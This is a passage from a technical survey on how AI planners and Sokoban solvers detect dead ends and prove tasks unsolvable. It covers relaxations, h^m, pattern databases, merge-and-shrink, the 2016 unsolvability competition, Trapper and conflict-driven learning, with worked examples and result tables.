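A solver can build these tables in advance because Sokoban's rules are exact and a push always has the same result. An exhaustive search therefore needs to determine only once whether each arrangement is a deadlock. Small departures from the rules can make the results wrong, as with the invalid solutions to puzzles 15 and 18.

The tables also work only for deadlocks with local causes. Three boxes that block one another remain a deadlock whatever the player does with the other thirteen, so the solver can recognise them without examining the whole position. The truck problem from the first section has no such local cause. If a truck must visit 20 cities with nine units of fuel and no way to refuel, any ten unvisited cities make the task impossible, but nine do not. A table of minimal patterns for that amount of fuel would need 184,756 entries, one for each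 set of ten cities, to detect what a planner could find by comparing the number of unvisited cities with the units of fuel left.

Finally, a pattern has to recur often enough to justify the effort of finding it. Rolling Stone could use its 4 by 5 tables on all 90 puzzles because a corner works the same way in every maze. Cazenave and Jouandeau's tables are useful in only one maze, so they have to save enough time in a single search to justify hours of preparation. Pattern search looks only at boxes that are obstructing a solution in the current position, and those boxes often stay in place for many pushes. Planners for other domains can learn from failed searches in a similar way.

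### Festival and the current solvers

Festival was the first solver to complete all 90 puzzles. Shoham and Schaeffer (2020), in *The FESS Algorithm*, report that it took 229 seconds in total. Rolling Stone had solved 57, or 59 when its usual limit on positions was raised tenfold. Faster hardware helped Festival, but Rolling Stone's small gain from the higher limit suggests that more computing power alone would not have let it solve all 90.

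Festival is sound in what it discards: it abandons a push only after proving that it leads to a dead end. If every push from a position leads to a dead end, it marks that position as one too, and passes the result back up the search. It may still explore a deadlock that it does not recognise. To avoid getting stuck there, it groups positions by four measures and takes turns between the groups:

- how many boxes are on goals, counted in an order that should not block later boxes
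- how many separate areas the boxes divide the floor into
- how many passages between rooms the boxes obstruct
- how many boxes are in areas that the planned order will soon close off.

If Festival misses a deadlock, it may still improve on some of these measures for a while, but progress eventually stops and the search turns to other positions. The last measure also helps Festival avoid entering some deadlocks. Shoham and Schaeffer did not establish how much of the improvement came from the measures and how much from the search method. With only the first measure, Festival solved 70 puzzles, while a more conventional search with the same information solved 65.

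Meger (2025) reports that four solvers could complete all 90 puzzles in *XSokoban* by March 2025. Curry, which learns from a graded series of puzzles, had 24 hours per puzzle, while the other three had ten minutes. Meger no longer considers the set a suitable benchmark because all its puzzles have their goals clustered in one room or corner, and many solvers have special techniques for that layout.

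Sokoban Solver Statistics' *Open Test Suite* (2025) covers 10,083 puzzles with more varied layouts. With ten minutes per puzzle, Festival solved 9,636 and the next best solver, Sokolution, solved 9,556. The suite includes 323 puzzles that none of the four tested solvers could solve, and Meger notes that solvers still cannot solve most large puzzles and many medium-sized ones.

Deadlock patterns remain useful in newer variants of the game. *Solving Multi-Agent Sokoban via LaCAM* (2026) presents a planner for puzzles with several players. When its estimate of the remaining distance has not fallen for 64 steps, the planner treats the search as stuck and restarts from the initial position with different random choices. According to the paper, adding more of the deadlock patterns known from ordinary Sokoban should improve the planner further.

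## How do relaxations and abstractions prove that a goal is out of reach?

The Sokoban solver Rolling Stone uses a pattern search that leaves boxes out of a position, because if the easier puzzle has no solution, neither does the real one. General planners similarly replace the task with an easier one in which every real plan still works. If the easier task has no plan from a state, that state is a dead end. This test is sound whatever the planner leaves out, but it misses any dead end whose cause the simplification removes.

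Planners simplify tasks in two main ways. A relaxation drops some of the rules. An abstraction merges states and keeps every transition between them, which leaves a smaller task to search.

### The delete relaxation

The delete relaxation removes the delete effects from every action, so a fact that becomes true stays true. A planner tests a state as follows:

1. Start with the set of facts that are true in the state.
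2. Find every action whose preconditions are all in the set, and put its add effects into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops growing.
4. If a goal fact is missing from the set, flag the state as a dead end.

Each round adds at least one fact, so the number of rounds never exceeds the number of facts, and the test takes polynomial time. The test is sound because the set always contains everything a real plan could have made true up to that point. This reasoning applies when preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. If a precondition requires a fact to be false, FF adds an opposite fact, such as "not-at-A", and the relaxation may then treat the fact and its opposite as true at once.

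Suppose the truck from the first section has driven to D and back. It is in A with one unit of fuel and still has to visit B and C. In the first round, the drives from A to B and from A to C are both applicable, so the set gains visited-B and visited-C, and the test doesn't detect the dead end. In reality, the first drive would empty the tank, but the relaxed truck reaches B while also remaining in A with its unit of fuel, so it can use the same unit again to reach C.

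The relaxation flags a state in the truck problem only when the tank is empty and a required city is still unvisited. It therefore flags the same states as the "empty tank" rule and misses one of the ten dead ends. Other consumed resources, such as money or free spaces, cause the same problem because actions use them up by deleting facts, and the relaxation ignores deletions.

Many planning heuristics build on the delete relaxation. They estimate distances differently but detect largely the same dead ends. Hoffmann proves that FF's heuristic returns infinity for the same states as *h*⁺, the length of the shortest plan for the relaxed task. Computing *h*⁺ exactly is NP-hard, so FF detects the same dead ends with much less computation.

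### Four classes of domain

The study in which Hoffmann found that the delete relaxation misses no dead ends in 24 of 30 benchmark domains sorts the domains into four classes:

| Class | Dead ends | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected | none, because every step has a direct way back | Blocksworld (two versions), Briefcaseworld, Depots, Driverlog, Ferry, Fridge, Gripper, Hanoi, Logistics |
| Harmless | none, although some steps have no direct way back | Grid, Miconic-SIMPLE, Miconic-STRIPS, Movie, Pipesworld, PSR, Satellite, Simple-Tsp, Tireworld, Zenotravel |
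| Recognised | some, and the delete relaxation detects them all | Dining-Philosophers, Optical-Telegraph, Rovers, Schedule |
| Unrecognised | some, and the delete relaxation can miss them | Airport, Assembly, Freecell, Miconic-ADL, Mprime, Mystery |

The figure of 24 overstates how well the relaxation detects dead ends, because 20 of those domains have none. In the ten domains that do have dead ends, it detects all of them in only four.

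In Rovers, the only way into a dead end is to collect a soil or rock sample with a rover that cannot reach a lander to send its data. Each sample is available only once. Ignoring deletes does not give the rover a new route, so the relaxed task has no plan either. Mystery and Mprime are delivery domains with fuel that cannot be replenished, and the relaxation can miss their dead ends for the same reason as in the truck problem. Zenotravel has no dead ends because aircraft can refuel. Airport is also in the worst class, because two planes that block each other on a taxiway can pass through each other in a relaxed plan.

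For all six domains in the worst class, Hoffmann constructs tasks in which a search can pass through arbitrarily many unrecognised dead ends in a row. Every such region contains a local minimum, where no available step improves the estimate, and further searching cannot escape it because the goal is out of reach. However, a domain's class depends on its worst task. Miconic-ADL, a lift-scheduling domain, has no dead ends if the passengers have no special restrictions. FF was among the best planners of its time in both Miconic-ADL and Freecell, even though both are in the worst class. The study covers only solvable tasks, so it does not measure how often the relaxation can prove that a task has no plan.

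### Tracking which facts can be true together

A stronger test takes account of conflicts between facts. The heuristic *h*ᵐ estimates how many actions it takes to make a set of facts *F* true, but it considers at most *m* facts at a time. Its value is defined as follows:

- If every fact in *F* is true now, the value is 0.
- If *F* contains more than *m* facts, the value is the largest value of any subset with *m* facts.
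- Otherwise, the planner considers each action *a* that adds at least one fact in *F* and deletes none. Just before *a*, all the facts in pre(*a*) ∪ (*F* \ add(*a*)) must be true. The value of *F* is one more than the smallest value of any of these earlier sets, or infinity if no action gives a finite value.

A planner can find the infinite values by working forwards from the current state. It marks every set of up to *m* facts that is true in that state, then every set that some action can produce from marked sets, until it finds no more. If the goal contains an unmarked set of up to *m* facts, the state is a dead end. The method can miss a dead end when it splits a larger set into parts, because the parts may each be reachable separately but not together.

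When *m* = 1, *h*ᵐ is the heuristic *h*ᵐᵃˣ, which detects the same dead ends as the delete relaxation. Haslum's *hm(P) = h1(Pm)* shows that a planner can also obtain *h*ᵐ by applying *h*¹ to a modified task in which single facts represent sets of the original facts.

In the earlier example, the truck is in A with one unit of fuel and two cities, B and C, left to visit. One drive reaches either city, so *h*¹ is 1. For *h*², the planner must consider visited-B and visited-C as a pair. If C is visited last, fuel-1 and visited-B must both be true just before the drive to C, because that drive needs fuel-1. But any drive to B deletes fuel-1, and no action can restore it, so that pair is unreachable. The same argument applies if B is visited last, so *h*² is infinite and the planner has found the dead end.

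Now give the truck two units of fuel and three cities, B, C and D. Two units are enough for any two cities, so every pair of goal facts is reachable and *h*² is 2. For *h*³, the planner considers all three goal facts at once. Suppose D comes last. The truck must then have fuel left after visiting B and C:

- It cannot still have two units, because it has already driven.
- It could have one unit only if a single drive had taken it from two units to one. That drive visits just one of B and C, so the truck would have had to visit the other with its tank still full, which is impossible.

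The set {fuel-1, visited-B, visited-C} is therefore unreachable, and *h*³ is infinite.

In general, a truck with *k* units of fuel and *k* + 1 cities to visit can reach any *k* of them, so *h*ᵐ stays finite until *m* reaches *k* + 1, when it becomes infinite. The work grows steeply with *m*, because a task with *n* facts has roughly *n*ᵐ sets to track. Proving that the truck with nine units of fuel can't visit all 20 cities requires *m* = 10. If the truck starts in a twenty-first city, the model has 52 facts and about 15.8 billion sets of exactly ten.

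Most of those sets are irrelevant to the dead end, so a planner can save work by tracking only some of them. Haslum's *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* describes a planner that starts with the plain delete relaxation and looks for a relaxed plan. If that plan does not work in the real task, the planner strengthens the relaxation and tries again. If the task is unsolvable, the planner is guaranteed to reach a relaxation with no plan eventually, although the strengthened task may have become exponentially large by then. Steinmetz and Hoffmann choose the sets during the search, in response to dead ends the heuristic missed.

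### Projections and pattern databases

Abstraction methods usually describe a state by variables with several possible values. For the truck, one variable gives its position, another gives its fuel level, and a yes-or-no variable for each city records whether the truck has visited it. A projection keeps some of the variables and removes every mention of the others from the actions, the initial state and the goal. Since this only removes conditions, any plan for the original task still works in the projection.

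A pattern database stores the distance to the goal from every state of a projection, which keeps only some of the problem's variables. To evaluate a real state during the search, the planner uses that state's values for those variables to look up the stored distance. If the distance is infinite, the real state is a dead end.

If we keep the fuel level and the variables for B and C, the projection has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 abstract states. Four of these have more cities left than units of fuel, and together they cover all ten dead ends. If we drop the fuel level, the truck can drive forever, and if we drop the variable for B, that city no longer counts toward the goal. With *k* units of fuel and *k* + 1 cities, the smallest projection that has no plan needs *k* + 2 variables, one for the fuel and one for each city.

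Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013), in *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, look for such a projection with a program that checks every variable on its own, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops as soon as it finds a projection with no plan. It skips groups that contain no goal variable, which the empty plan always solves, and groups that split into unconnected parts, which it can check separately. The program runs in polynomial time for any fixed group size, but the number of groups rises quickly with their size. With 50 variables, there are 1,225 pairs and over two million groups of five.

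In one test task, several agents have to cross a grid, and once an agent has stepped on a tile, the others can't use it. A wall with a gap one tile wide divides the grid, so only one agent can get through. A projection that keeps only two of the agents is enough to prove that the task has no plan, even though the others may enlarge the full search enormously.

The program proved all six of their test tasks unsolvable, though for one it had to go up to groups of seven variables. With 30 minutes per task, *h*ᵐ proved four and a standard method for building pattern databases proved three. Ordinary planners, including FF, proved at most one. Bäckström and colleagues acknowledge that six tasks are a small and probably biased sample. On a larger set of 183 unsolvable tasks that other researchers put together the following year, the method proved only 39 unsolvable, while a blind search, which uses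 no heuristic, proved 66.

### Merge-and-shrink

The larger test set comes from *“Distance”? Who Cares?* (Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba, 2014), which studies merge-and-shrink, a more flexible kind of abstraction than projection. Merge-and-shrink includes every variable but keeps less detail about each, whereas a projection ignores some variables completely. It starts with the values of one variable and merges in another by forming all combinations of their values. If there are too many combinations, it shrinks the result by treating some of them as the same. It then merges in the next variable.

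Earlier merge-and-shrink heuristics had to estimate distances to the goal, so they tried to keep states with different distances separate. Hoffmann and colleagues designed theirs to return only infinity or 0, which lets the planner merge many more states. In the truck problem, the 16 combinations of fuel level and visits to B and C need at least four groups to preserve distances: two drives from the goal, one drive, none, and dead ends. Two groups are enough to preserve only whether a plan exists.

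The planner cannot form those two groups directly, because that requires already knowing which states are dead ends. It needs evidence that two combinations are safe to merge. Actions that involve only variables the planner has already included can provide this evidence, because variables added later cannot block them. If such actions lead from one combination to another and back, either both have a plan or neither does, so the planner can merge them. Once it has included all the goal variables, it can also merge the goal with any combination that can reach it through such actions.

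If every shrinking step is safe in this sense, the abstraction is a sound and complete detector, but it may be far too large to build. Practical versions therefore limit its size and preserve the effects of only some actions, so they miss some dead ends but still raise no false alarms.

With 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task, the best versions proved 119 of the 183 tasks unsolvable. The best earlier merge-and-shrink heuristic proved 98, as did an exhaustive search that used compact logical representations of large sets of states. *h*ᵐᵃˣ proved 78. Much of the improvement came from a better order for merging the variables, while the new safe shrinking steps helped significantly in two of the eight domains. *h*ᵐᵃˣ still did better in the domain with the wall and the gap, where it proved 21 of 25 tasks unsolvable and merge-and-shrink proved at most 11 without help from *h*ᵐᵃˣ. Hoffmann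 and colleagues also tried their heuristics on solvable tasks, to avoid dead ends on the way to the goal, and report only limited success.

### Heuristics that return infinity wrongly

Some heuristics do not preserve every real plan. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) describes the causal graph heuristic, which estimates the cost of changing a variable by considering only the variables on which it directly depends. This smaller problem is still NP-complete, so the heuristic solves it greedily, fixing the lowest-cost way to reach each value without backtracking.

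Suppose the cheapest way to move a parcel to a depot sends a van down a one-way street, but the next step needs the van where it started. The heuristic then finds no continuation and returns infinity, even if a more expensive way of moving the parcel would have left the van at its starting point.

Fast Downward treats these states as dead ends anyway, because in Helmert's experience false alarms are rare. If the search runs out of other states, the planner checks the remaining ones with a separate, sound detector. It reports that the task has no plan only if this detector confirms that they are all dead ends. Otherwise it restarts the search with FF's heuristic, whose infinite values are always correct. A false alarm can therefore slow the search but cannot make the planner wrongly report that a task is unsolvable. Helmert never saw the causal graph heuristic fail on a solvable task. The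 planner restarted only on some unsolvable lift tasks, which the sound detector could not recognise as unsolvable.

### The 2016 competition

Before 2016, the international planning competitions focused on finding plans and most of their tasks were solvable, so a planner gained little from proving that no plan existed. In *Unplannability IPC Track*, Muise and Lipovetzky (2015) proposed a competition for unsolvable tasks, like those that already existed for logic solvers. They expected techniques for detecting unsolvable tasks to also help with planning under uncertainty, where a planner may need to recognise that a simplified, deterministic version of its problem has no solution.

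The Unsolvability International Planning Competition gave planners 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. Each planner had to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown", and scored only for correctly identifying unsolvable tasks. The organisers included solvable tasks, some of them difficult, to discourage planners from answering "unsolvable" whenever they failed to find a plan. One false claim disqualified a planner from the whole domain.

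The winner was Aidos, which Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, in *Fast Downward Aidos*, entered in three versions. Each is a portfolio, a planner that runs several methods one after another. Aidos 1 and Aidos 2 combine three new ones:

- **Dead-end pattern databases** keep only the useful entries of ordinary pattern databases, namely the abstract states that are reachable and have no path to the goal. For the truck projection described above, this leaves four entries out of 16. Aidos discards each full database after extracting these entries, which leaves memory for many more projections.
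- **Dead-end potentials** assign a number to every state. If no action can lower the number, and it is already higher than in any goal state, the goal is out of reach. The number is a sum of weights for facts and pairs of facts, and a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, finds suitable weights.
- **Resource detection** looks for a variable that can only run down, such as fuel. Aidos removes it from the task, assigns costs to the actions that use it, and searches for the cheapest plan. If even that plan costs more than the resource allows, the task has no plan.

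Potentials handle the truck problem with far less computation than *h*ᵐ. One such potential is the fuel shortfall, which is the number of required cities left minus the units of fuel left. No drive can lower it, and in a goal state it is at most 0. After the trip to D and back it is 2 − 1 = 1, so the goal is out of reach. The same formula works for 20 cities and nine units of fuel, where *h*ᵐ would have to track billions of sets.

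Aidos 1 first runs potentials for one second and pattern databases for four, because both can often show in less than a second that the initial state is a dead end. It then runs resource detection for up to seven minutes and gives most of the remaining time to pattern databases. Aidos 2 divides the time evenly between the three methods. For Aidos 3, an automatic procedure chose 11 configurations from a wider range of methods and set how long each should run.

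All three versions proved more tasks unsolvable than any other entrant, according to the archived code release, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020). Seipp and colleagues later ran them again on the competition's tasks and hardware, together with their separate parts:

| Planner | Tasks proved unsolvable | In the limited-fuel delivery domain |
|---|---|---|
| Aidos 1 | 263 | 14 |
| Aidos 2 | 261 | 14 |
| Aidos 3 | 251 | 14 |
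| Potentials alone | 234 | 5 |
| Pattern databases alone (up to 300 seconds to build) | 195 | 14 |
| Blind search | 174 | 2 |
| Resource detection alone | 34 | 9 |

Potentials were the most successful single method. In six domains, they identified the initial state of every unsolvable task as a dead end, so no search was needed. But they did poorly in the delivery domain with limited fuel, where pattern databases proved almost three times as many tasks unsolvable. Simple counting proves the truck problem unsolvable because every city is one drive from every other, which is not the case in tasks with realistic road maps.

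Resource detection added nothing to what the other methods could do. It found a suitable variable in only three domains, and it can handle only one resource at a time. In a domain with two rovers, Aidos counted the energy of only one, so the other could achieve every goal without using any of the counted energy.

All the planners in the table also used *h*² before the search to find pairs of facts that can never be true together and remove actions that require such a pair. Without this step, Aidos 1 proved 243 tasks unsolvable instead of 263, and blind search proved 137 instead of 174.

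The runner-up was SymPA, which searches from both the initial state and the goal and handles large sets of states at once. Torralba writes in *SymPA* that it developed from the planner that won the 2014 competition for finding optimal plans. That planner was not suitable for proving unsolvability, so Torralba had to redesign its abstractions.

### Improvements since Aidos

*Tailoring Pattern Databases for Unsolvable Planning Instances* (Ståhlberg, 2017) builds each projection one variable at a time, always adding the variable that gives the largest share of dead ends among the abstract states. A projection with many dead ends is more likely to have one at the initial state, which proves the task unsolvable. The method improved on the pattern databases in Aidos but not on the full Aidos portfolio.

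To test how much a better choice of projections could help, Ståhlberg used a computer cluster to generate 20 million random pattern databases for each task and kept the 1,500 with the most dead ends. In most domains, the new method found about as many dead ends in 20 minutes as the selected databases, which took weeks to compute. A better choice of variables at the same size limit would therefore have helped little.

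Combining projections with other information helped more. A projection may contain paths to the goal that pass through impossible states, such as two agents on the same tile in the grid task, because it omits the conditions that rule them out. Ståhlberg used *h*³ to find sets of facts that can never be true together, then removed the states that contain them. In one task about buying goods on a budget, this raised the average share of dead ends in a pattern database from 3.6% to 88.4%.

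On the 183 tasks that Hoffmann and colleagues assembled, Ståhlberg's best version proved 147 unsolvable, compared with 132 for the dead-end pattern databases from Aidos and 148 for SymPA. The complete Aidos portfolio proved 170, but its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated because Seipp and colleagues used the same tasks to choose and tune its methods.

The set includes 20 sliding-tile puzzles, in which the player moves numbered tiles into the one empty space until they are in order. Blind search and every method in Ståhlberg's comparison proved exactly ten of them unsolvable. A short mathematical argument shows that all 20 are unsolvable, because every move preserves a certain parity, odd or even, and the starting position's parity differs from the goal's. None of the simplified tasks that these planners built was both small enough to search and detailed enough to preserve that parity.

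## Can a planner find inescapable regions in advance or learn from those it meets?

In the unsolvable sliding-tile puzzles, the states that share the starting position's parity form a trap with no goal state in it. A planner can look for such traps before it searches, or it can wait until a search has exhausted a region without finding the goal, then work out why and avoid similar regions. Either way, it needs a compact description of the trap, which may contain too many states to list.

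### How Trapper finds traps

Trapper, the program that Lipovetzky and colleagues developed, describes a trap by small sets of facts. A state belongs to the trap if it contains at least one of these sets. The user chooses the maximum size of a set, *k*, and Trapper then works as follows:

1. List every set of up to *k* facts that can be true together but cannot be true in a goal state.
2. For each set *B* and each action *a* that could be applicable when *B* is true, work out which facts must be true afterwards. These are ((*B* ∪ pre(*a*)) \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). Draw a link from *B* to every listed set that this result contains.
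3. Mark *B* if the result of some action contains no listed set, because that action may lead out of the region.
4. Mark *B* if all its links for some action lead to marked sets. Repeat this step until there is nothing more to mark.

The unmarked sets describe a trap. If a state contains one of them, every applicable action leads to a state that also contains one. No goal state contains any of these sets, so all states in the trap are dead ends. If the initial state is among them, the task has no plan.

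Lipovetzky and colleagues give an example with two variables, X and Y, which can each be 1, 2 or 3. Both start at 1, and the goal is for both to be 3. Each action raises one variable by 1, but raising either variable to 3 resets the other to 1. The task has no plan, because the last action would have to raise one variable to 3, which resets the other.

The delete relaxation ignores the resets. The heuristic *h*ᵐᵃˣ returns 2, the number of steps needed to bring either variable to 3 on its own, and a full relaxed plan has four steps. Both numbers are finite, so the relaxation does not detect the dead end.

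Trapper can prove the task unsolvable with single facts. Four facts are incompatible with the goal: X=1, X=2, Y=1 and Y=2. Raising X from 1 to 2 replaces one of these facts with another. Raising X from 2 to 3 removes X=2, but the reset makes Y=1 true. The same applies with X and Y swapped, so Trapper marks none of the four facts, and they describe a trap. The initial state contains two of them.

If raising Y to 3 no longer resets X, the task has a plan, which is to raise X to 3 and then Y. Trapper first marks Y=2, because raising Y to 3 leaves no listed fact that is certain to be true. It then marks Y=1, which leads to Y=2. Next it marks X=2, because raising X to 3 leads only to Y=1. Finally it marks X=1, and no trap remains.

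For sets of the same size, neither Trapper nor *h*ᵐ is always better. Trapper needs only single facts for the original two-variable task, where *h*¹ fails. But *h*² does better when the truck from the first section is back in A with one unit of fuel and has yet to visit B and C. It detects this dead end by tracking pairs of facts, while Trapper needs sets of three and a model that includes opposite facts such as "not-visited-B". The trap then consists of {fuel-1, not-visited-B, not-visited-C}, {fuel-0, not-visited-B} and {fuel-0, not-visited-C}.

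Lipovetzky and colleagues also describe a Sokoban puzzle with a box at each end of a narrow passage and the goals outside it. If the player is outside too, the puzzle has no solution, because the player would have to be between the boxes to push them out. *h*² does not detect this at the start, because it treats the ends of the passage as free once the boxes have moved. Trapper can describe the trap with sets of three facts, one for the player's position and one for each box.

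### Traps in practice

Lipovetzky and colleagues tested Trapper on 210 tasks from eight domains with dead ends, allowing an hour per task. They added it to breadth-first search, which examines all states one step from the start, then all states two steps away, and so on. The table shows how many tasks the search solved:

| Domain | Tasks | No traps | Single facts | Up to two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
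| Airport | 50 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| Floortile | 20 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Mystery | 30 | 13 | 24 | 18 |
| Pegsol | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 20 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Trucks | 30 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Two others | 40 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 210 | 51 | 70 | 70 |

The two kinds of trap produced equal totals but differed greatly in where they helped and how long they took to find. In Floortile, a floor-painting domain, only the traps with pairs helped. In Airport, there were so many pairs that Trapper often ran out of time before the search began. In a separate test, finding single-fact traps took 0.1 seconds on average, and finding traps with pairs took almost five minutes. A stronger planner, which already used a good distance estimate, solved 73 tasks without traps, 86 with single-fact traps and 76 with pairs.

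Trapper found no traps in Pegsol, a domain based on peg solitaire, although *h*² found over a thousand dead ends in a search of the same states.

The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose *k* in advance. A small *k* may exclude important sets, but increasing it makes Trapper examine many irrelevant ones. When Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested the method on 327 tasks from the 2016 unsolvability competition, traps with up to two facts raised the number of tasks proved unsolvable only from 131 to 138. Single facts produced a trap in just one domain. One possible reason is that their version used a simpler test of whether a set is incompatible with the goal.

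### Learning from an exhausted region

A search that does not learn can waste a lot of effort on one mistake. In an example from *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, a search explored over 300 nodes below an unrecognised dead end before running out of budget.

In 2016, Steinmetz and Hoffmann adapted a technique from SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. When a solver's choices lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices caused it and avoids that combination from then on. Rolling Stone's pattern search does something similar with groups of boxes.

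Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner uses a detector called *h*ᶜ. It works like *h*ᵐ but tracks only the sets of facts in a chosen collection *C*, rather than all sets of up to *m* facts. At first, *C* contains only single facts, so the detector finds the same dead ends as the delete relaxation. The planner adds larger sets when the search finds a dead end that the detector missed.

Steinmetz (2022), in *Conflict-Driven Learning in AI Planning State-Space Search*, illustrates the method with a rover that must bring two rock samples to its base. The only roads connect a central hub to the base, site 1 and site 2. Sample 1 is at site 1 and sample 2 at site 2. The rover starts at the hub with two units of energy, and each drive uses one. The job takes five drives, so the initial state is a dead end. These are the states that matter:

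| State | Rover | Energy | Sample 1 | Flagged at first? | Flagged after learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | hub | 2 | site 1 | no | no |
| *s*₁ | site 1 | 1 | site 1 | no | yes |
| *s*₂ | site 1 | 1 | on the rover | no | yes |
| *s*₃ | site 2 | 1 | site 1 | no | yes |
| *s*₄ | base | 1 | site 1 | no | yes |

**Exhausting a region.** During the search, the rover drives to site 1 (*s*₁) and picks up the sample (*s*₂). From either state, it can drive back to the hub, but it arrives with no energy. The detector already flags the resulting state as a dead end because the rover cannot move even in the relaxed task. The rover's only other actions are putting down the sample and picking it up again, which switch between *s*₁ and *s*₂. The search has now explored everything reachable from these two states, so both are dead ends.

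A planner that labelled a state only after labelling all its successors would never reach this conclusion, because *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to each other. Cazenave and Jouandeau's Sokoban tables miss some deadlocks for the same reason. Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner avoids the problem by checking the whole region together.

To find the cause, the planner works backwards from the goal. To deliver sample 1, the rover must reach the base, which requires being at the hub with energy left. In the relaxed task, the rover can drive from site 1 to the hub and still have the unit of energy it used to get there. The detector missed the requirement that "rover at hub" and "energy-1" be true at the same time.

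A set of facts is suitable if no state in the region contains it and the detector can already prove it unreachable from every exit. Such a set is out of reach from the whole region. The pair {rover at hub, energy-1} meets both conditions. Neither *s*₁ nor *s*₂ has the rover at the hub, and energy-1 is unreachable from both exits, where the battery is empty. The planner therefore adds the pair to *C*.

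**Recognising other states.** The detector now flags *s*₁ and *s*₂. It also flags *s*₃ and *s*₄, which the search has not yet explored, because the rover would need the same pair to reach the base from site 2, or to fetch sample 1 from site 1. Every drive from *s*₀ therefore leads to a dead end, so the planner has proved that the task has no plan. It explored the actions from three states, whereas the same search without learning would have needed six.

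The planner uses depth-first search, which explores everything below one state before trying an alternative. It therefore finishes some regions early, when it can still apply what it learned from them to other branches. Each time it learns from a region, it also rechecks the states on the path that led there. If the detector now flags one of them, the planner skips that state's remaining branches.

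### Turning a dead end into a nogood

Computing *h*ᶜ for every state becomes slow as *C* grows, so Steinmetz and Hoffmann also derive nogoods, which are much faster to check. To derive one, the planner takes a state where *h*ᶜ is infinite and tries making additional facts true, one at a time. If *h*ᶜ remains infinite after a fact is added, the planner can leave that fact out of the nogood.

Applying this to *s*₁ can show that the position of sample 2 is irrelevant and that having the rover at site 2 as well would not help. The resulting nogood covers every state in which the rover is at site 1 or site 2, has at most one unit of energy, and has not delivered sample 1. This includes *s*₃ but not *s*₄, where the rover is at the base. The planner checks its nogoods first and computes *h*ᶜ only if none applies.

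*PRP Rebooted* (2023) uses a similar method for actions with several possible outcomes. It removes details from a dead end as long as the delete relaxation still identifies what remains as a dead end.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested their planner on three domains with limited resources. The budgets ranged from half the minimum needed to 1.4 times that amount, so some tasks had a plan and others did not. The planner had 30 minutes to find a plan or prove that none existed:

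| Domain | Tasks | Same search without learning | With learning | Best merge-and-shrink planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMystery (deliveries with limited fuel) | 300 | 52 | 184 | 253 |
| Rovers | 300 | 12 | 208 | 147 |
| TPP (purchases on a budget) | 50 | 17 | 25 | 31 |

On tasks that the search could solve both with and without learning, learning typically made it several hundred times smaller in NoMystery and Rovers. Some lessons must therefore have applied beyond the region they came from, because otherwise both versions would have explored the same states. Results against existing methods were mixed, with merge-and-shrink doing better in two of the three domains. In most of the other domains tested, learning often made the search smaller but took more time than it saved.

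### Traps with known exits

Combining *h*ᶜ with another detector duplicates work. Whenever *h*ᶜ flags a state, it also flags every state reachable from it. So to learn one new dead end, the planner must also make *h*ᶜ flag any dead ends reachable from that state that the other detector already detects.

In 2017, Steinmetz and Hoffmann avoided this with a broader kind of trap, defined relative to a dead-end detector. It is a set of non-goal states from which each action leads either to another state in the set or to a state that the detector recognizes as a dead end.

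In the rover example, two sets of facts together describe such a trap relative to the delete relaxation: {energy-1, sample 1 at site 1} and {rover at site 1, energy-1, sample 1 on rover}. The rover can drive away from any of these states, but doing so empties its battery, and the relaxation flags the new state as a dead end. The states with an empty battery lie outside the trap, so it is not a trap in the ordinary sense.

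The planner can learn this trap from *s*₁ and *s*₂. For each state, it first keeps only one fact that conflicts with the goal: "sample 1 at site 1" for *s*₁ and "sample 1 on rover" for *s*₂. The second fact alone is too general, because a rover already at the base could drop the sample there, so the planner adds "rover at site 1" to the second set. A rover with two units of energy could still escape, so the planner also adds "energy-1" to both sets. Every action now leads back into the trap or to a known dead end, so the planner stops. The learned trap also covers *s*₃ and *s*₄.

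Steinmetz and Hoffmann compared these methods on the 327 competition tasks and on 325 resource tasks with budgets too small for any plan. The table shows how many tasks each method proved unsolvable:

| Method | Competition tasks | Resource tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Search with no detector | 131 | 34 |
| Traps found in advance, up to two facts | 138 | 37 |
| Learned traps | 129 | 304 |
| Learned *h*ᶜ | 118 | 288 |
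| Pattern databases from Aidos | 166 | 262 |
| Pattern databases with learned traps | 155 | 321 |
| Aidos | 236 | 283 |
| Modified Aidos | 259 | 261 |
| Modified Aidos with learned traps | 246 | 321 |

On the resource tasks, learning traps was far more effective than finding them in advance, even with no other detector to build on. On the competition tasks, Steinmetz and Hoffmann made eight comparisons with and without learned traps, and learning raised the total in four and lowered it in the other four. The largest drop, from 134 to 106, came with a merge-and-shrink detector. In the peg solitaire domains, the learned traps covered no new states, so the time spent on them was wasted. The modified Aidos leaves out two techniques that do not work with trap learning, including its resource detection.

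### When learning is worthwhile

According to Steinmetz, learning from dead ends is worthwhile only if the search finds them quickly, the lessons apply to other states, and learning saves more effort than it takes. Tasks with limited resources often meet these conditions, but few other benchmark domains do. Steinmetz acknowledges that the techniques are not yet an "empirical breakthrough".

Even a resource task can be too hard if proving it unsolvable requires counting. Steinmetz describes a task in which the agent must flip *n* switches, each flip uses one unit of a resource, and only *n* − 1 units are available. To prove the task unsolvable, *h*ᶜ must track every combination of 1 to *n* − 1 flipped switches, which is over a million sets for 20 switches. Learned traps also need exponentially many sets. A table of dead-end patterns has the same difficulty with the truck that has too little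 fuel for 20 cities.

A detector that counts, such as the state equation, can immediately prove such a task unsolvable. The state equation is a linear program that compares how often actions must use up each fact with how often they can produce it. Steinmetz also applied conflict-driven learning to this detector, adding sets of facts for it to count. The number of resource tasks it proved unsolvable rose from 16 to 263 out of 325, while its total on the competition tasks stayed at 193. This suggests that the choice of detector matters as much as whether the planner learns.

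### How this differs from learning by experience

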